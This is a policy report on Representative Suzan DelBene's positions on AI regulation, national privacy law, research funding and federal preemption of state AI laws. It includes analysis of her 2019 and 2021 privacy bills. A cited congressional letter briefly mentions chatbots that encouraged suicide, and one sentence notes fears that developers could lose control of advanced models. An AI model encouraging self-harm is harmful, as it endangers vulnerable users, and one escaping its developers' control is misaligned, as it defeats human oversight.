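# Suzan DelBene's public statements on artificial intelligence regulation and innovation

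## DelBene's technology background and support for innovation

Suzan DelBene, a Democrat, has represented Washington state's first congressional district, which includes Seattle suburbs, in the US House of Representatives since 2012. Before entering politics, she worked in the technology industry, including twelve years at Microsoft. Her main argument about artificial intelligence is that the United States needs a national data privacy law before it can regulate AI well. Her support for new technology and public research predates that argument, and most of it has little to do with AI.

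### Career and offices

DelBene studied biology at Reed College and started out in immunology research. She then earned an MBA at the University of Washington and moved into business. As her office recounts in *Full Biography*, she helped start the online retailer drugstore.com and ran Nimble Technology, a business software company. Her last post at Microsoft was corporate vice president for mobile communications. In 2010 Washington's governor made her director of the state's Department of Revenue, where she ran a tax amnesty that brought in $345 million, according to an earlier *Full Biography* from her office.

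DelBene still had a family tie to Microsoft after she left the company. Her husband, Kurt DelBene, was leading its Office division in July 2013, when the business news site Xconomy interviewed her for *Rep. DelBene Talks Immigration Reform, Electronic Privacy, Sales Tax*. DelBene, then in her first full term, said Congress needed people who understood technology so that policy would work in the real world "as opposed to stymieing innovation or ignoring innovation". Her examples were copyright law from 1976 and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which governs when the authorities may read people's electronic messages. Congress had updated neither, and she thought the delay could get in the way of innovation. On this view, outdated laws are a problem for industry as well as the public, and she has since said much the same about privacy.

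DelBene sat on the House Judiciary Committee at the time. She now sits on Ways and Means, which writes tax law and handles trade and much of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. That seat explains much of her work on AI, because it lets her question officials about AI in Medicare and at the tax agency. Privacy bills, however, go mainly through the Energy and Commerce Committee.

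She also chaired the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign organisation for House races, in the 2024 and 2026 election cycles. Democrats won the House in November 2026. On 4 December Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader who expects to become speaker in January, appointed her deputy to the speaker, a post he created for her (Solender, 2026, *Jeffries creates a kitchen Cabinet of close allies*). *WA Rep. Suzan DelBene named to House Democratic leadership* (Bertram, 2026) reports that she will start when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. She will ensure that new members have staff, support and mentoring. A Politico report, reposted on VoteWiser's page *Suzan DelBene*, counted 82 incoming members and placed the job outside the elected leadership. None of the announced duties concern technology, but the post will keep her close to the speaker, who has the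 most control over what reaches the House floor.

### The gap in US privacy law

The United States has no national privacy standard, a single federal law on how organisations may collect, use and sell personal data. Federal privacy laws instead cover particular sectors, such as health care, where the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits when doctors, hospitals and insurers may disclose a patient's records. Suzan DelBene relied on HIPAA in November 2026, when she, Mark Takano and Sara Jacobs wrote to the Defense Secretary about reports that his department had searched service members' medical records to identify transgender troops. Her office called the searches a potential violation of HIPAA in its news feed, *DelBene, Suzan RSS Articles* (2026). No comparable federal law covers most of the personal data that shops, apps and search engines collect.

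States have filled the gap with their own comprehensive privacy laws. *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (American Legal Blogger, 2026) reported that 20 states had such laws at the start of 2026 and 24 had them by June. *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*, from the news agency IANS (2026), put the number at 22 that same month. The totals depend partly on which laws each source counts as comprehensive.

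A federal law could leave those state laws standing or displace them, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has fought over preemption repeatedly. The SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill before the House in 2026, would replace the state laws with a single standard. Law360 reported in *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* that, at a hearing in June, backers presented the bill as a commonsense extension of what states already do, while opponents called it a weak framework that favours companies over consumers. *US State Privacy Laws Overview* (2025), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes similar debates over two earlier federal bills, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act and the American Privacy Rights Act.

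A national standard would also need an enforcer. The usual candidate is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as when a company breaks a promise in its privacy policy. It has no general privacy law to enforce, but DelBene's privacy bill would create one.

### Connected devices, smart cities and digital trade

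Most of DelBene's work to promote innovation concerns technology or science in general. Only a meeting with small businesses in April 2026 and a research bill she cosponsors deal directly with AI. A letter about Meta's data centres relates to it indirectly.

Her early technology work was on the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday objects and machines that carry sensors and exchange data over a network. In January 2015 she and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, formed a congressional caucus on the subject, a voluntary group of members with no power to write or pass laws. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported the launch the week after the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, where connected devices had been a main topic (GeekWire archive page, *Suzan DelBene*). She introduced the IoT Readiness Act in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The bill would have the Federal Communications Commission,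 the agency that manages US airwaves, collect data on connected devices so that Congress could plan for the radio spectrum they will need.

DelBene and Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, sought more money in their smart cities bill, which proposed $220 million a year in federal funding for programmes in which local governments use sensors and data to run services such as traffic lights. DelBene introduced the House version in 2017 and again in 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2025. No version has left committee, according to LegisLetter's page *Suzan DelBene*. Her two bills on immersive technology, such as virtual reality, from 2024 and 2025 have got no further.

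This is normal for a House bill, and it would be unfair to read much into it. Still, DelBene's record here consists more of proposals than of laws. LegisLetter marks two of the bills it lists from 2017 onwards as passed, and they deal with infant formula and landslides. No title on the list contains "artificial intelligence", although one bill from November 2025 would repeal a Medicare pilot that relies on AI. Smart-city systems and connected devices produce the kind of data that companies use to train and run AI, but DelBene based her case for them on public services and on planning for new devices.

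In 2022 she pursued the same interest internationally with House Resolution 1294 on digital trade, which covers online sales, digital services and the movement of data across borders. The resolution calls on the United States to negotiate "strong, inclusive, and forward-looking rules" with like-minded countries. Its long title lists privacy, free speech, worker rights and an open internet among the American values those rules should protect, but does not mention AI. The resolution links trade and privacy, two of her themes, as she did again when she later claimed that a privacy law would give the United States more influence abroad. It would have expressed the opinion of the House without legal force, and it stayed in committee.

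### The Shopify meeting

Suzan DelBene met business owners at the new Bellevue office of Shopify, a company whose software runs online shops. The participants included a tack shop, a record seller and a chocolate maker. Quiver Quantitative's *DelBene Engages with Washington Small Businesses on Tariffs and AI Development* (2026) dates the meeting to 2 April 2026. Her office's press release on the meeting, *DelBene Discusses Tariffs, AI with WA Small Businesses*, contains statements from three sources, only one of which is DelBene.

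DelBene spoke of a changing "policy and technological landscape" and said "we need to ensure that entrepreneurs can keep up with their larger competitors". She also said she had championed "smart trade and technology policy" so that businesses of all sizes could continue to innovate. Her quoted remarks did not mention AI, and she proposed no rule or programme for it.

Her staff made the stronger statements about AI, calling it the biggest change in buying and selling since the internet began, with challenges as well as opportunities for small firms. They also wrote that 58% of small businesses use generative AI, up from 23% in 2023. Jeff Sadosky, Shopify's head of US government and public affairs, went further. He called AI "the biggest unlock for small businesses in a generation" and said that a person selling handmade goods from home now has the same tools as a Fortune 500 retailer. His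 claims are partly a sales pitch, since Shopify sells such tools.

The two percentages match those in *Empowering Small Business* (2025), a report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is a business lobby. The Chamber worked with the firm Teneo Research, which surveyed 3,870 companies with fewer than 250 employees online in June 2025. The share of companies that reported using AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. The 2025 figure covers several kinds of tool, with 44% of companies using chatbots, 20% coding tools and 16% image tools. A firm whose owner occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to run its stockroom. Use is almost certainly growing, but the share of firms that have tried AI at work is a poor measure of how much they depend on it.

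DelBene's staff also wrote that larger corporations have adopted AI faster. That may well be right, but the Chamber's survey left out large companies, so it can't confirm the claim. The survey also doesn't settle Sadosky's point about equal tools. Among the small firms that use AI, 63% rely mostly or entirely on tools that other companies built, and only 8% develop mainly their own, while a large retailer can use other companies' tools and also build its own.

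In the document from which DelBene's office takes its adoption figures, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asks Congress for a national privacy law with "strong preemption" of state laws and a national AI framework that would displace comprehensive state AI laws. It supports these requests with the finding that 65% of small firms worry about the cost of complying with different state rules on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points in a year. DelBene also wants a single privacy standard, but her office's use of the adoption figures does not commit her to the Chamber's other proposals.

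### Research funding

In a 2013 interview with Xconomy, DelBene drew on her time in biotechnology to argue for long-term public investment. She said the basic research behind a new drug might take 20 years, while Congress relied on short-term spending bills. "That's not how you can invest in technology innovation," she said. She has kept this position, which applies to the only AI-specific research funding bill in her record.

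That bill is the CREATE AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in March 2025. It would establish a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data. According to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), a task force appointed at Congress's request proposed the resource, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot in early 2024. The reasoning is that advanced AI research needs more computing power than most universities and small companies can afford. The House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), describes the aim as wider participation in AI development.

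LegiScan's page *US HB2385* (2025) lists DelBene among the bill's sponsors, who include 26 Democrats and nine Republicans. The Science Committee, of which she is not a member, approved an amended version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Her sponsorship is good evidence that she favours public support for AI research, but weak evidence of any more detailed view, since a cosponsor need only sign on and she appears to have made no public statement about the bill.

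DelBene has said far more about medical research. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, moved to cap its payments for "indirect costs", such as electricity, administration and waste disposal, at 15%. Each institution negotiates its own rate. The Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle had a rate of 76%, and the cap would have cost it about $125 million a year. DelBene visited the centre on 18 February and warned that "if we stop investing, we'll be in a dangerous place", as GeekWire reported in *Chilling, dramatic, horrific*. In *DelBene Highlights Damage of Federal Research Cuts to Patients, Medical Research*, from her office, she spoke "as a former researcher" and called the cuts illegal.

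The administration replied that spending less on overheads would leave more for research, and that large foundations pay only 10% to 15%. Fred Hutch's president, Thomas Lynch, answered that the centre rarely accepts gifts with too little for overheads, and has to find the difference elsewhere when it does. Courts blocked the cap, so its full effects are unknown. President Trump later signed a budget that gave the NIH a record of nearly $49 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review. UW Medicine, the University of Washington's medical school and hospitals, is one of the biggest recipients of NIH funding in DelBene's state. Its federal funding still fell by almost 20% in the year to June 2026, OPB reported in *UW struggles to see medical research through as Trump administration guts funding* (2026).

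In 2026, Suzan DelBene, Jamie Raskin and Lori Trahan led 122 colleagues in a letter opposing a proposed rule that would give political appointees the final say over federal grants. In *DelBene, Raskin, Trahan Call on Trump Administration to Stop Inserting MAGA Agenda*, her office presented the letter as a defence of expert review at the NIH. Neither the letter, as her office described it, nor her statements at Fred Hutch dealt with AI.

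In October 2026, when Meta was reportedly seeking to claim the federal research tax credit for its data centres, DelBene and three colleagues, one of them a Republican, led a letter asking Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to hold any claim to the credit's legal test. To qualify, work must be technological in nature, address a technical uncertainty, aim to develop or improve a product or process, and involve experimentation. Buying proven servers and cooling equipment does not become research "merely because they are installed at unprecedented scale", the lawmakers wrote in the letter, which DelBene's office published. They called the credit "an important tool for promoting American innovation". Although the dispute involves the AI industry, it is about tax rather than how companies should build or use AI. The letter does show DelBene separating support for research from support for a large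 technology company's spending.

A week earlier she had sided with large technology employers. When the administration suspended Microsoft, Adobe and other companies from a programme through which skilled foreign workers obtain permanent residence, she said the move would end up "hamstringing innovation, competitiveness, and ultimately American workers".

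## The argument that privacy law must come before AI rules

In *Want Protection From AI?*, a 2023 op-ed for *Newsweek*, Suzan DelBene compared regulating AI to building a house. She wrote that Congress has to lay a foundation before it adds "the second and third story", and she wanted that foundation to be a national privacy standard.

DelBene's argument begins with the immense amount of data companies need to build AI. She thought the text used to train ChatGPT may have included people's posts on social media and online forums. Companies can get such data because it is "largely unprotected" and available to anyone willing to pay. Developers don't have to disclose where they got it, which she also blamed on the lack of a privacy law. She contrasted this with medical studies, which mostly need participants' approval because HIPAA protects patients' records. Data from fitness apps has no such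 protection.

Her examples included Google, which scanned Gmail inboxes for years to sell targeted ads, and Zoom, which changed its data policy after critics accused it of training AI on customers' audio and video.

DelBene wrote that biased input data will produce biased results, citing facial recognition systems that developers had trained largely on data from white people. She also argued that the United States needs its own privacy law if it wants "a seat at the international table" on AI.

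In the op-ed, DelBene left several AI questions for later without proposing answers: how banks, hospitals and the military may use AI, who owns the rights to AI-created content, and how to limit misinformation and disinformation.

A few weeks later, she was less strict about privacy law coming first. In *Statement of Representative Suzan DelBene*, DelBene (2023) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that Congress "certainly should" discuss guardrails for sensitive uses of AI and ways to avoid bias, with privacy as "a central part of that conversation". Congress could follow that advice by working on privacy and AI at the same time. She also called privacy a matter of civil rights that "goes beyond just AI", and said that checks on companies should continue after a law passes.

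In 2021 she had given a more practical reason for starting with privacy. When Todd Bishop of GeekWire asked about her decision to leave AI and facial recognition out of her privacy bill, DelBene replied that many lawmakers did not understand them well, and that a broader bill would add "another layer of complexity" and make it harder to win support. She wanted Congress to pass a limited bill and build on it. Her 2021 argument was about how to get a bill through Congress, while the one in the op-ed is about what AI rules need. The 2021 argument is easier to defend, although her limited bill did not pass either.

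### What her bill would have required

U.S. Congress' *Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act* (2021) separates sensitive information from other personal data. The bill defines sensitive information to include health, genetic and biometric data, precise location, private messages, religious beliefs, immigration status and anything about children under 13. For other personal data, companies would only have to let people opt out.

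A company would need opt-in consent to sell or share sensitive data only if the recipient planned to use it for purposes outside the company's own privacy notice. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Comparison of the CCPA & CPRA with Pending 2021 Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2021) describes the provision in much the same way. DelBene described a broader requirement to GeekWire, saying that companies collecting sensitive information would "have to get your consent before they can do that". Her description fits the 2019 version better.

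Privacy notices would have to be short, free and in plain language. They would state why the company wants the data, which kinds of third party will receive it and how to withdraw consent. An independent auditor would check the company's privacy controls, and the company would publish whether it had passed.

The FTC would write the detailed rules and enforce them. If it did not act on a violation within 60 days, a state attorney general could ask a federal court to order the company to stop. The bill contains no private right of action, so individuals could not sue companies under it. It would also displace most state privacy laws.

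DelBene changed the bill considerably between 2019 and 2021. The 2019 column below follows a draft of the *Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act* (U.S. Congress, 2019) dated a few days before she introduced the bill.

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in consent for sensitive data | For collection, use or sharing | For sale or sharing outside the purposes in the notice |
| Outside audits | Every year | Every two years |
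| Exempt from audits | Companies with sensitive data on 5,000 people or fewer | 250,000 people or fewer a year |
| Time to fix a violation before enforcement | None | 30 days, if the violation was not wilful |
| New FTC staff | 50, including 15 with technology expertise | 500, including 50 with technology expertise |
| Extra FTC funding | $35 million | $350 million |

The later version requires less of companies and gives the FTC ten times the staff and money. It also no longer requires companies to tell people how long they will keep their data or whether they will use it to build profiles of them, two disclosures that matter for AI. DelBene may have wanted some of this loosening from the start. In *The Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act*, her one-page summary of the earlier bill, she already promised audits every two years, although the 2019 text required them annually.

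Privacy groups were unenthusiastic about the 2019 bill. *Grading on a Curve* (2020), a scorecard from the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), gave it a C, the second-lowest grade among eleven bills. Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, did not support the bill as written but praised its rules on notices and its extra funding for the FTC. The 2021 bill attracted 29 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.R.1816*.

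The bill lapsed on 3 January 2023, at the end of that Congress, according to Digital Policy Alert's *The Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act*. DelBene does not appear to have reintroduced it. *US Federal Privacy Legislation Tracker* (Fazlioglu, 2025), which lists proposals in the current Congress up to September 2025, does not include it. Capitol Releases' *Suzan K. DelBene*, an archive of her press releases, shows that she introduced a bill in June 2026 to require warrants for emails and digital records, but shows no new version of the privacy bill that spring. These lists do not cover every month since 2023, so a reintroduction is unlikely but possible.

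### Training a chatbot on forum posts

The op-ed's main example was AI that learns from what people write online. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on posts from two public forums, one about cooking and one about diabetes. Would DelBene's 2021 bill have required the writers' consent?

Recipes are not on the bill's list of sensitive information, so someone who posts about cooking would have, at most, a right to opt out. The list does include health information about an identifiable person, such as a named person's post about living with diabetes. However, the definition excludes "publicly available information", which the bill does not define, and a post that anyone can open without an account very likely fits that phrase. The company would therefore almost certainly not need consent for either forum. The 2019 version contains the same exclusion.

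Even the right to opt out is uncertain here. The bill gives this right to "users" and requires controllers to honor it, but it defines controllers as those who decide how to process *sensitive* information. A company that only scraped public posts could argue that it is not a controller and that the writers are not its users. The bill also does not specify what opting out would mean for a model the company had already trained.

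Posts on a members-only forum would have more protection. The forum would need its members' consent to sell their posts about diabetes to an AI developer, unless its privacy notice already covered that purpose. But it could probably train its own chatbot on the posts without asking, because the bill exempts "internal research" to develop products from opt-in consent, as long as the use fits what people would reasonably expect from the company. Zoom could have relied on the same exemption, so the bill might not have stopped one of the practices DelBene complained about.

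DelBene's privacy bill would not have made developers disclose where their data came from either, although a privacy law could include such a rule. It would have required companies to list only the kinds of sensitive data they collect and the kinds of third parties they share it with.

The exclusion of public data matters because public web pages were a main source of training data for early chatbots. DelBene wrote that ChatGPT "was trained on 45 terabytes of data". The same figure appears in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives 45 terabytes as the size of the compressed text that OpenAI took from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, before filtering. Filtering reduced this to 570 gigabytes, about one eightieth as much, which made up 60% of the training mix. DelBene therefore cited the size of the unfiltered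 text, not the text used for training. The mistake barely weakens her point, since the filtered text still came to about 400 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

The source of the text is a bigger problem for her argument. Common Crawl is a nonprofit whose archive leaves out pages that require a login, and so misses much of social media, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). DelBene described companies paying for unprotected personal data, but OpenAI downloaded the Common Crawl text, so limits on the sale of data would not have prevented OpenAI from getting it.

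Public data can also reveal private facts. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, testified in 2024 that AI can work out whether someone is pregnant, or the state of their mental health, from information that seems harmless. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Warn Senators AI is Upping the Urgency for Federal Privacy Law* quotes him calling this "a serious gap in privacy protection." This is a good argument for a privacy law broader than DelBene's. Her bill would protect a medical record but let a company collect public posts that it could use to guess the diagnosis.

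### Biased data and facial recognition

DelBene was right that facial recognition has had a problem with bias. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested algorithms on 18.27 million photographs and found that most performed differently across demographic groups, according to the release reposted by Price (2019), *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*. The size of the gap depended on the algorithm. Some highly accurate systems for searching a database showed no detectable difference between groups in false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, according to a NIST summary reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

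Accuracy has improved since then. In slides using results for one developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother describes "broad durable gains" and warns about the continued use of old algorithms. Better overall accuracy does not prove that the gaps between groups have closed. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with a results table last updated in March 2025, still tracks how error rates vary by age, sex and race. DelBene's statement is valid as a warning about many systems, but too broad to apply to the best ones.

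The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to false matches as of March 2026.

It's less clear that a privacy law would help. Requiring consent gives people a say over their photographs, but it doesn't add the missing faces to a training set. The set could even become more lopsided if some groups consent less often than others. DelBene's bill sets no accuracy standard and doesn't prohibit discrimination by algorithms. Some errors also have causes other than the training data. NIST notes that failures to match two photographs of the same person depend strongly on image quality.

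A strict privacy law can even make it harder to test AI systems for bias, because testers need to know people's race or sex to see whether a system treats groups differently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, included an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use such data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias.

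DelBene's bill would probably cause fewer problems for bias testing. Its list of sensitive information includes biometric data but not race. Companies could still use biometric data for internal product research, and the bill also exempts scientific research that is in the public interest and poses no significant risk to consumers. It would allow most bias testing but not require it.

### Influence abroad

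DelBene also uses the EU as her main evidence that privacy law brings influence. She wrote that Europe had moved faster on AI "because it passed its privacy law in 2018". The EU actually adopted that law, the GDPR, in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. The earlier date slightly strengthens her argument, because the European Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021.

Still, the fact that the EU passed one law before the other doesn't show that the first made the second possible. The EU regulates many industries more readily than the United States does, which could explain both laws. DelBene testified that without a clear domestic policy "we aren't able to shape standards abroad", but her evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. A government without a privacy law is a weaker model for others, but it can still negotiate over AI.

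Her own bill became more modest on this point. The 2019 text called for a US framework that "establishes global standards", while the 2021 text called for one that "complements" them.

Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, rejects the comparison with Europe. "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate," he said in June 2026, as *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* reported. In his view, a country gains more from having the best technology than from being the first to regulate.

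### The burden on companies and the limits of consent

Guthrie's remark reflects a common criticism that broad privacy rules slow down innovators. DelBene had answered several versions of this criticism in her 2021 GeekWire interview. Bishop told her that the team behind Amazon's Halo health band saw no need for an outside audit because it had its own controls. She replied that without audits people find out about a violation only "when something goes wrong", and that checks matter more when the law is new.

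She said the bill gave the FTC clear authority to enforce it and gave the states a role in enforcement. She left out a private right of action partly because she did not want to "overburden especially small businesses with litigation". She also argued that small firms would find one national law easier to follow than many state laws.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted much of this, calling the 2021 bill "a promising first step" in *U.S. Chamber Praises National Privacy Bill Introduced by Rep. DelBene*. That makes it hard to argue that the bill would have crushed business. Some small firms would still have faced audits, though, because the exemption depends on how many people's data a company holds. An AI start-up with ten employees and health data on 300,000 people would have needed one.

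Privacy advocates make the opposite complaint, that notice and consent rules require too little of companies. EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, told Congress in her 2026 *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that each of her son's football leagues requires her to download an app, and he can't play if she rejects the terms. Few people read privacy notices, so companies also have a reason to list every purpose they can think of. Fitzgerald wants data minimization instead, which would let a company collect only what it needs to provide the service a person has asked for.

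She was criticising a Republican bill, but much of this applies to DelBene's. The test for consent in DelBene's bill also depends on what the company wrote in its notice, and a company that listed AI training there might never have to ask. DelBene agrees in part, and told GeekWire that people click "agree" because they don't have time to read 30 or 40 pages. Her plain-language rule would shorten the notices, but it would not give Fitzgerald a way to refuse the terms and keep her son in the league.

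Fitzgerald also argues that a law built on individual rights needs a private right of action, because government agencies tend to pursue systemic problems rather than single complaints. The 500 extra FTC staff DelBene proposes would partly address this, but they would not get compensation for a person whose complaint the agency passed over, and state attorneys general could seek only court orders.

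DelBene may be more flexible than her own bill suggests. In both 2023 texts, she praised the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that the Energy and Commerce Committee approved in 2022. According to Fitzgerald, the bill passed the committee 53 to 2 and included data minimization and a limited private right of action.

### Whether privacy has to come first

Data minimization is the strongest argument for passing a privacy law before AI rules, as DelBene proposes. If companies may collect only the data a service requires, they have less personal data to feed into AI, whatever Congress later decides about AI itself. A witness made a similar point in testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, arguing for a federal privacy law, "especially one with strong data minimization", as a way to influence how AI develops. DelBene's 2021 bill mentions "reasonable limits"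 on collection in its opening statement of principles, but its binding rules set no such limit.

Congress could make some AI rules before it passes even a strong privacy law. For example, it could decide who owns an AI-generated picture, which is a question of copyright. It has already acted on one harm from AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, as Fazlioglu notes.

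Regulators have also been able to act on AI without a new privacy law. The FTC used its existing powers to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in its stores. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the system had produced more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. DelBene wrote that the government can only enforce existing rules, which she called "woefully outdated". A privacy law could have given the FTC clearer rules and perhaps let it act sooner.

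Waiting for a privacy law would also have taken a long time. House Republicans were still only proposing a national standard in April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* (2026) reported. By September, senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. One concern in Congress was that developers could lose control of their most advanced models, a danger that rules on personal data would do little to reduce.

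## Federal and state rules for privacy and AI

DelBene wants one federal privacy law to replace most state privacy laws, and she has explained why several times. Whether she wants the same for AI is much less clear. Republicans have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and in June 2026 a few Democrats backed a narrower limit on the states. No statement by DelBene on any of these proposals has come to light, though one may exist.

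### One privacy law instead of many

In her 2021 interview with GeekWire, DelBene said "it makes sense that states are moving forward" with privacy laws, because people had no protection without a federal one. But she worried that with differing state laws, people would struggle to know their rights and small businesses to know which rules to follow. She asked whether a company would have to "pop up a different dialog box" if a customer moved to another state. Virginia had just joined California in passing a law, and she thought two different laws were already a problem.

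She made the same case in November 2022 at an event held by the political news site Punchbowl News. "Without a federal standard, then we have states going on their own," she said, according to the site's *Event Takeaways*. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion that June in *Dobbs v. Jackson*, and DelBene thought the decision had exposed how vulnerable people's data was. Some lawmakers hoped that a bill protecting only children or women would pass more easily, but she wanted to "cover children, cover women, cover everyone."

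DelBene's privacy bill, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2021, would have turned this view into law. Section 9 would have barred state and local governments from adopting, keeping or enforcing any "law, regulation, rule, requirement, or standard" that was "related to the data privacy or associated activities of covered entities". States could have kept their laws on data-breach notices, biometrics and wiretapping, as well as "State laws like the Public Records Act".

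The clause is broad and not very well drafted. The bill defines the controllers, processors and third parties that have duties under it, but it never defines "covered entities", so courts would have to work out whom the clause protects from state law. The clause would also prevent states from going further than Congress, even if their voters wanted to. In 2023 DelBene's home state of Washington passed the My Health My Data Act, which restricts the collection of health data that HIPAA does not cover and lets people sue. Her clause would very likely displace a law like that, even though Washington's legislators passed it partly in response to *Dobbs*, the decision she had used to show why people needed protection.

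Congress has usually been more cautious and has mostly left state consumer privacy laws in place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025).

DelBene's clause would also cover some state AI laws. It would probably override a law requiring companies to get consent before training a model on personal data, because such a law regulates data privacy. A requirement to test powerful models for catastrophic risks would probably remain in force, since it has little to do with privacy. The clause makes an exception for biometrics, so states could keep different rules for facial recognition. That would leave companies with the patchwork DelBene dislikes in a field where AI is already widely used.

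Her 2023 op-ed is vaguer. "Strong national standards like privacy must be uniform throughout the country," DelBene wrote. The sentence is more naturally read as being about privacy alone, because the next sentences are about control over personal information and she goes on to describe her own privacy bill. But the word "like" could also extend it to AI rules, since the op-ed is about AI. She wrote it before Congress began to fight over state AI laws, so it is poor evidence of where she would stand in that fight.

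### Three attempts to limit state AI laws

The proposals since 2025 differ from one another, and from DelBene's privacy bill, in what states would get in exchange for their powers.

| | What states would lose | Federal rules in return | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelBene's privacy bill (2021) | Most privacy laws | Privacy rules that the FTC writes and enforces | Permanent |
| Moratorium in H.R. 1 (2025) | Power to enforce laws regulating AI | None | Ten years |
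| Executive order (December 2025) | Some federal money, if officials find their AI laws too burdensome | None | Open-ended |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws on the development of AI models | Risk plans, incident reports and audits for large developers | Three years |

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set period. It was part of H.R. 1, a budget bill, and covered laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", IAPP reported. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it. Senators then drafted a version that made money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme depend on compliance, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

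The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the moratorium, argued that the proposal failed because of how Republicans had written it to fit the special rules for budget bills. It warned against reading the vote as a sign that almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Republicans tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase quoted by WLF (2026), a free-market legal group. The order directs officials to identify state AI laws they consider too burdensome and withholds certain federal funds from those states, with exemptions for areas such as child safety, according to Nextgov's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*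 (2026) reported that six months later states were increasingly passing AI rules despite the order.

The third attempt was bipartisan. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the CREATE AI Act, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, the largest developers would have to write plans for handling risks before releasing a model, and report serious safety incidents to a federal centre for AI standards. The centre would get $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*.

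Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP adds that private auditors would check these developers twice a year, and that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. No agency could veto a release. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan interprets the draft as still allowing states to regulate how people and companies use AI. He also notes that the draft does not address data scraping, the practice behind the main example in DelBene's op-ed. Two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, supported the draft's release, but DelBene was not among its backers.

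### Votes and missing signatures

Without a statement from DelBene, the only evidence of her view of the moratorium is indirect and weak. No House Democrat voted for H.R. 1 in May 2025, when it contained the moratorium, or in July, when it no longer did. The bill also cut taxes, health spending and food aid, which gave Democrats many other reasons to oppose it, so their votes can't show what any one of them thought of the moratorium. In a November 2026 post reproduced on Votewiser's *Suzan K. DelBene WA Democratic Representative*, DelBene was still attacking the bill, blaming "Republicans' Big Ugly Bill" for 5.5 million people losing food assistance.

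DelBene's signature does not appear on the Office of Rep. Matsui's (2025) copy of a letter of 26 November 2025 that dealt only with state AI laws. Two other Washington Democrats, Kim Schrier and Pramila Jayapal, signed it. In the letter, Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and 80 colleagues told congressional leaders that they opposed a moratorium in the defence bill and the executive order that Trump was then preparing. They argued that Congress should not freeze state safeguards "when there are no meaningful federal protections in place", and gave examples of harm that states were trying to prevent, including deepfakes, scams and chatbots that had encouraged suicide.

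DelBene did not sign the letter, but that does not show she supported the moratorium. Most House Democrats did not sign it, including six of the eight from Washington state. Members skip letters for many reasons, such as hearing about them too late or preferring to work on something else, and DelBene was running her party's House campaign at the time.

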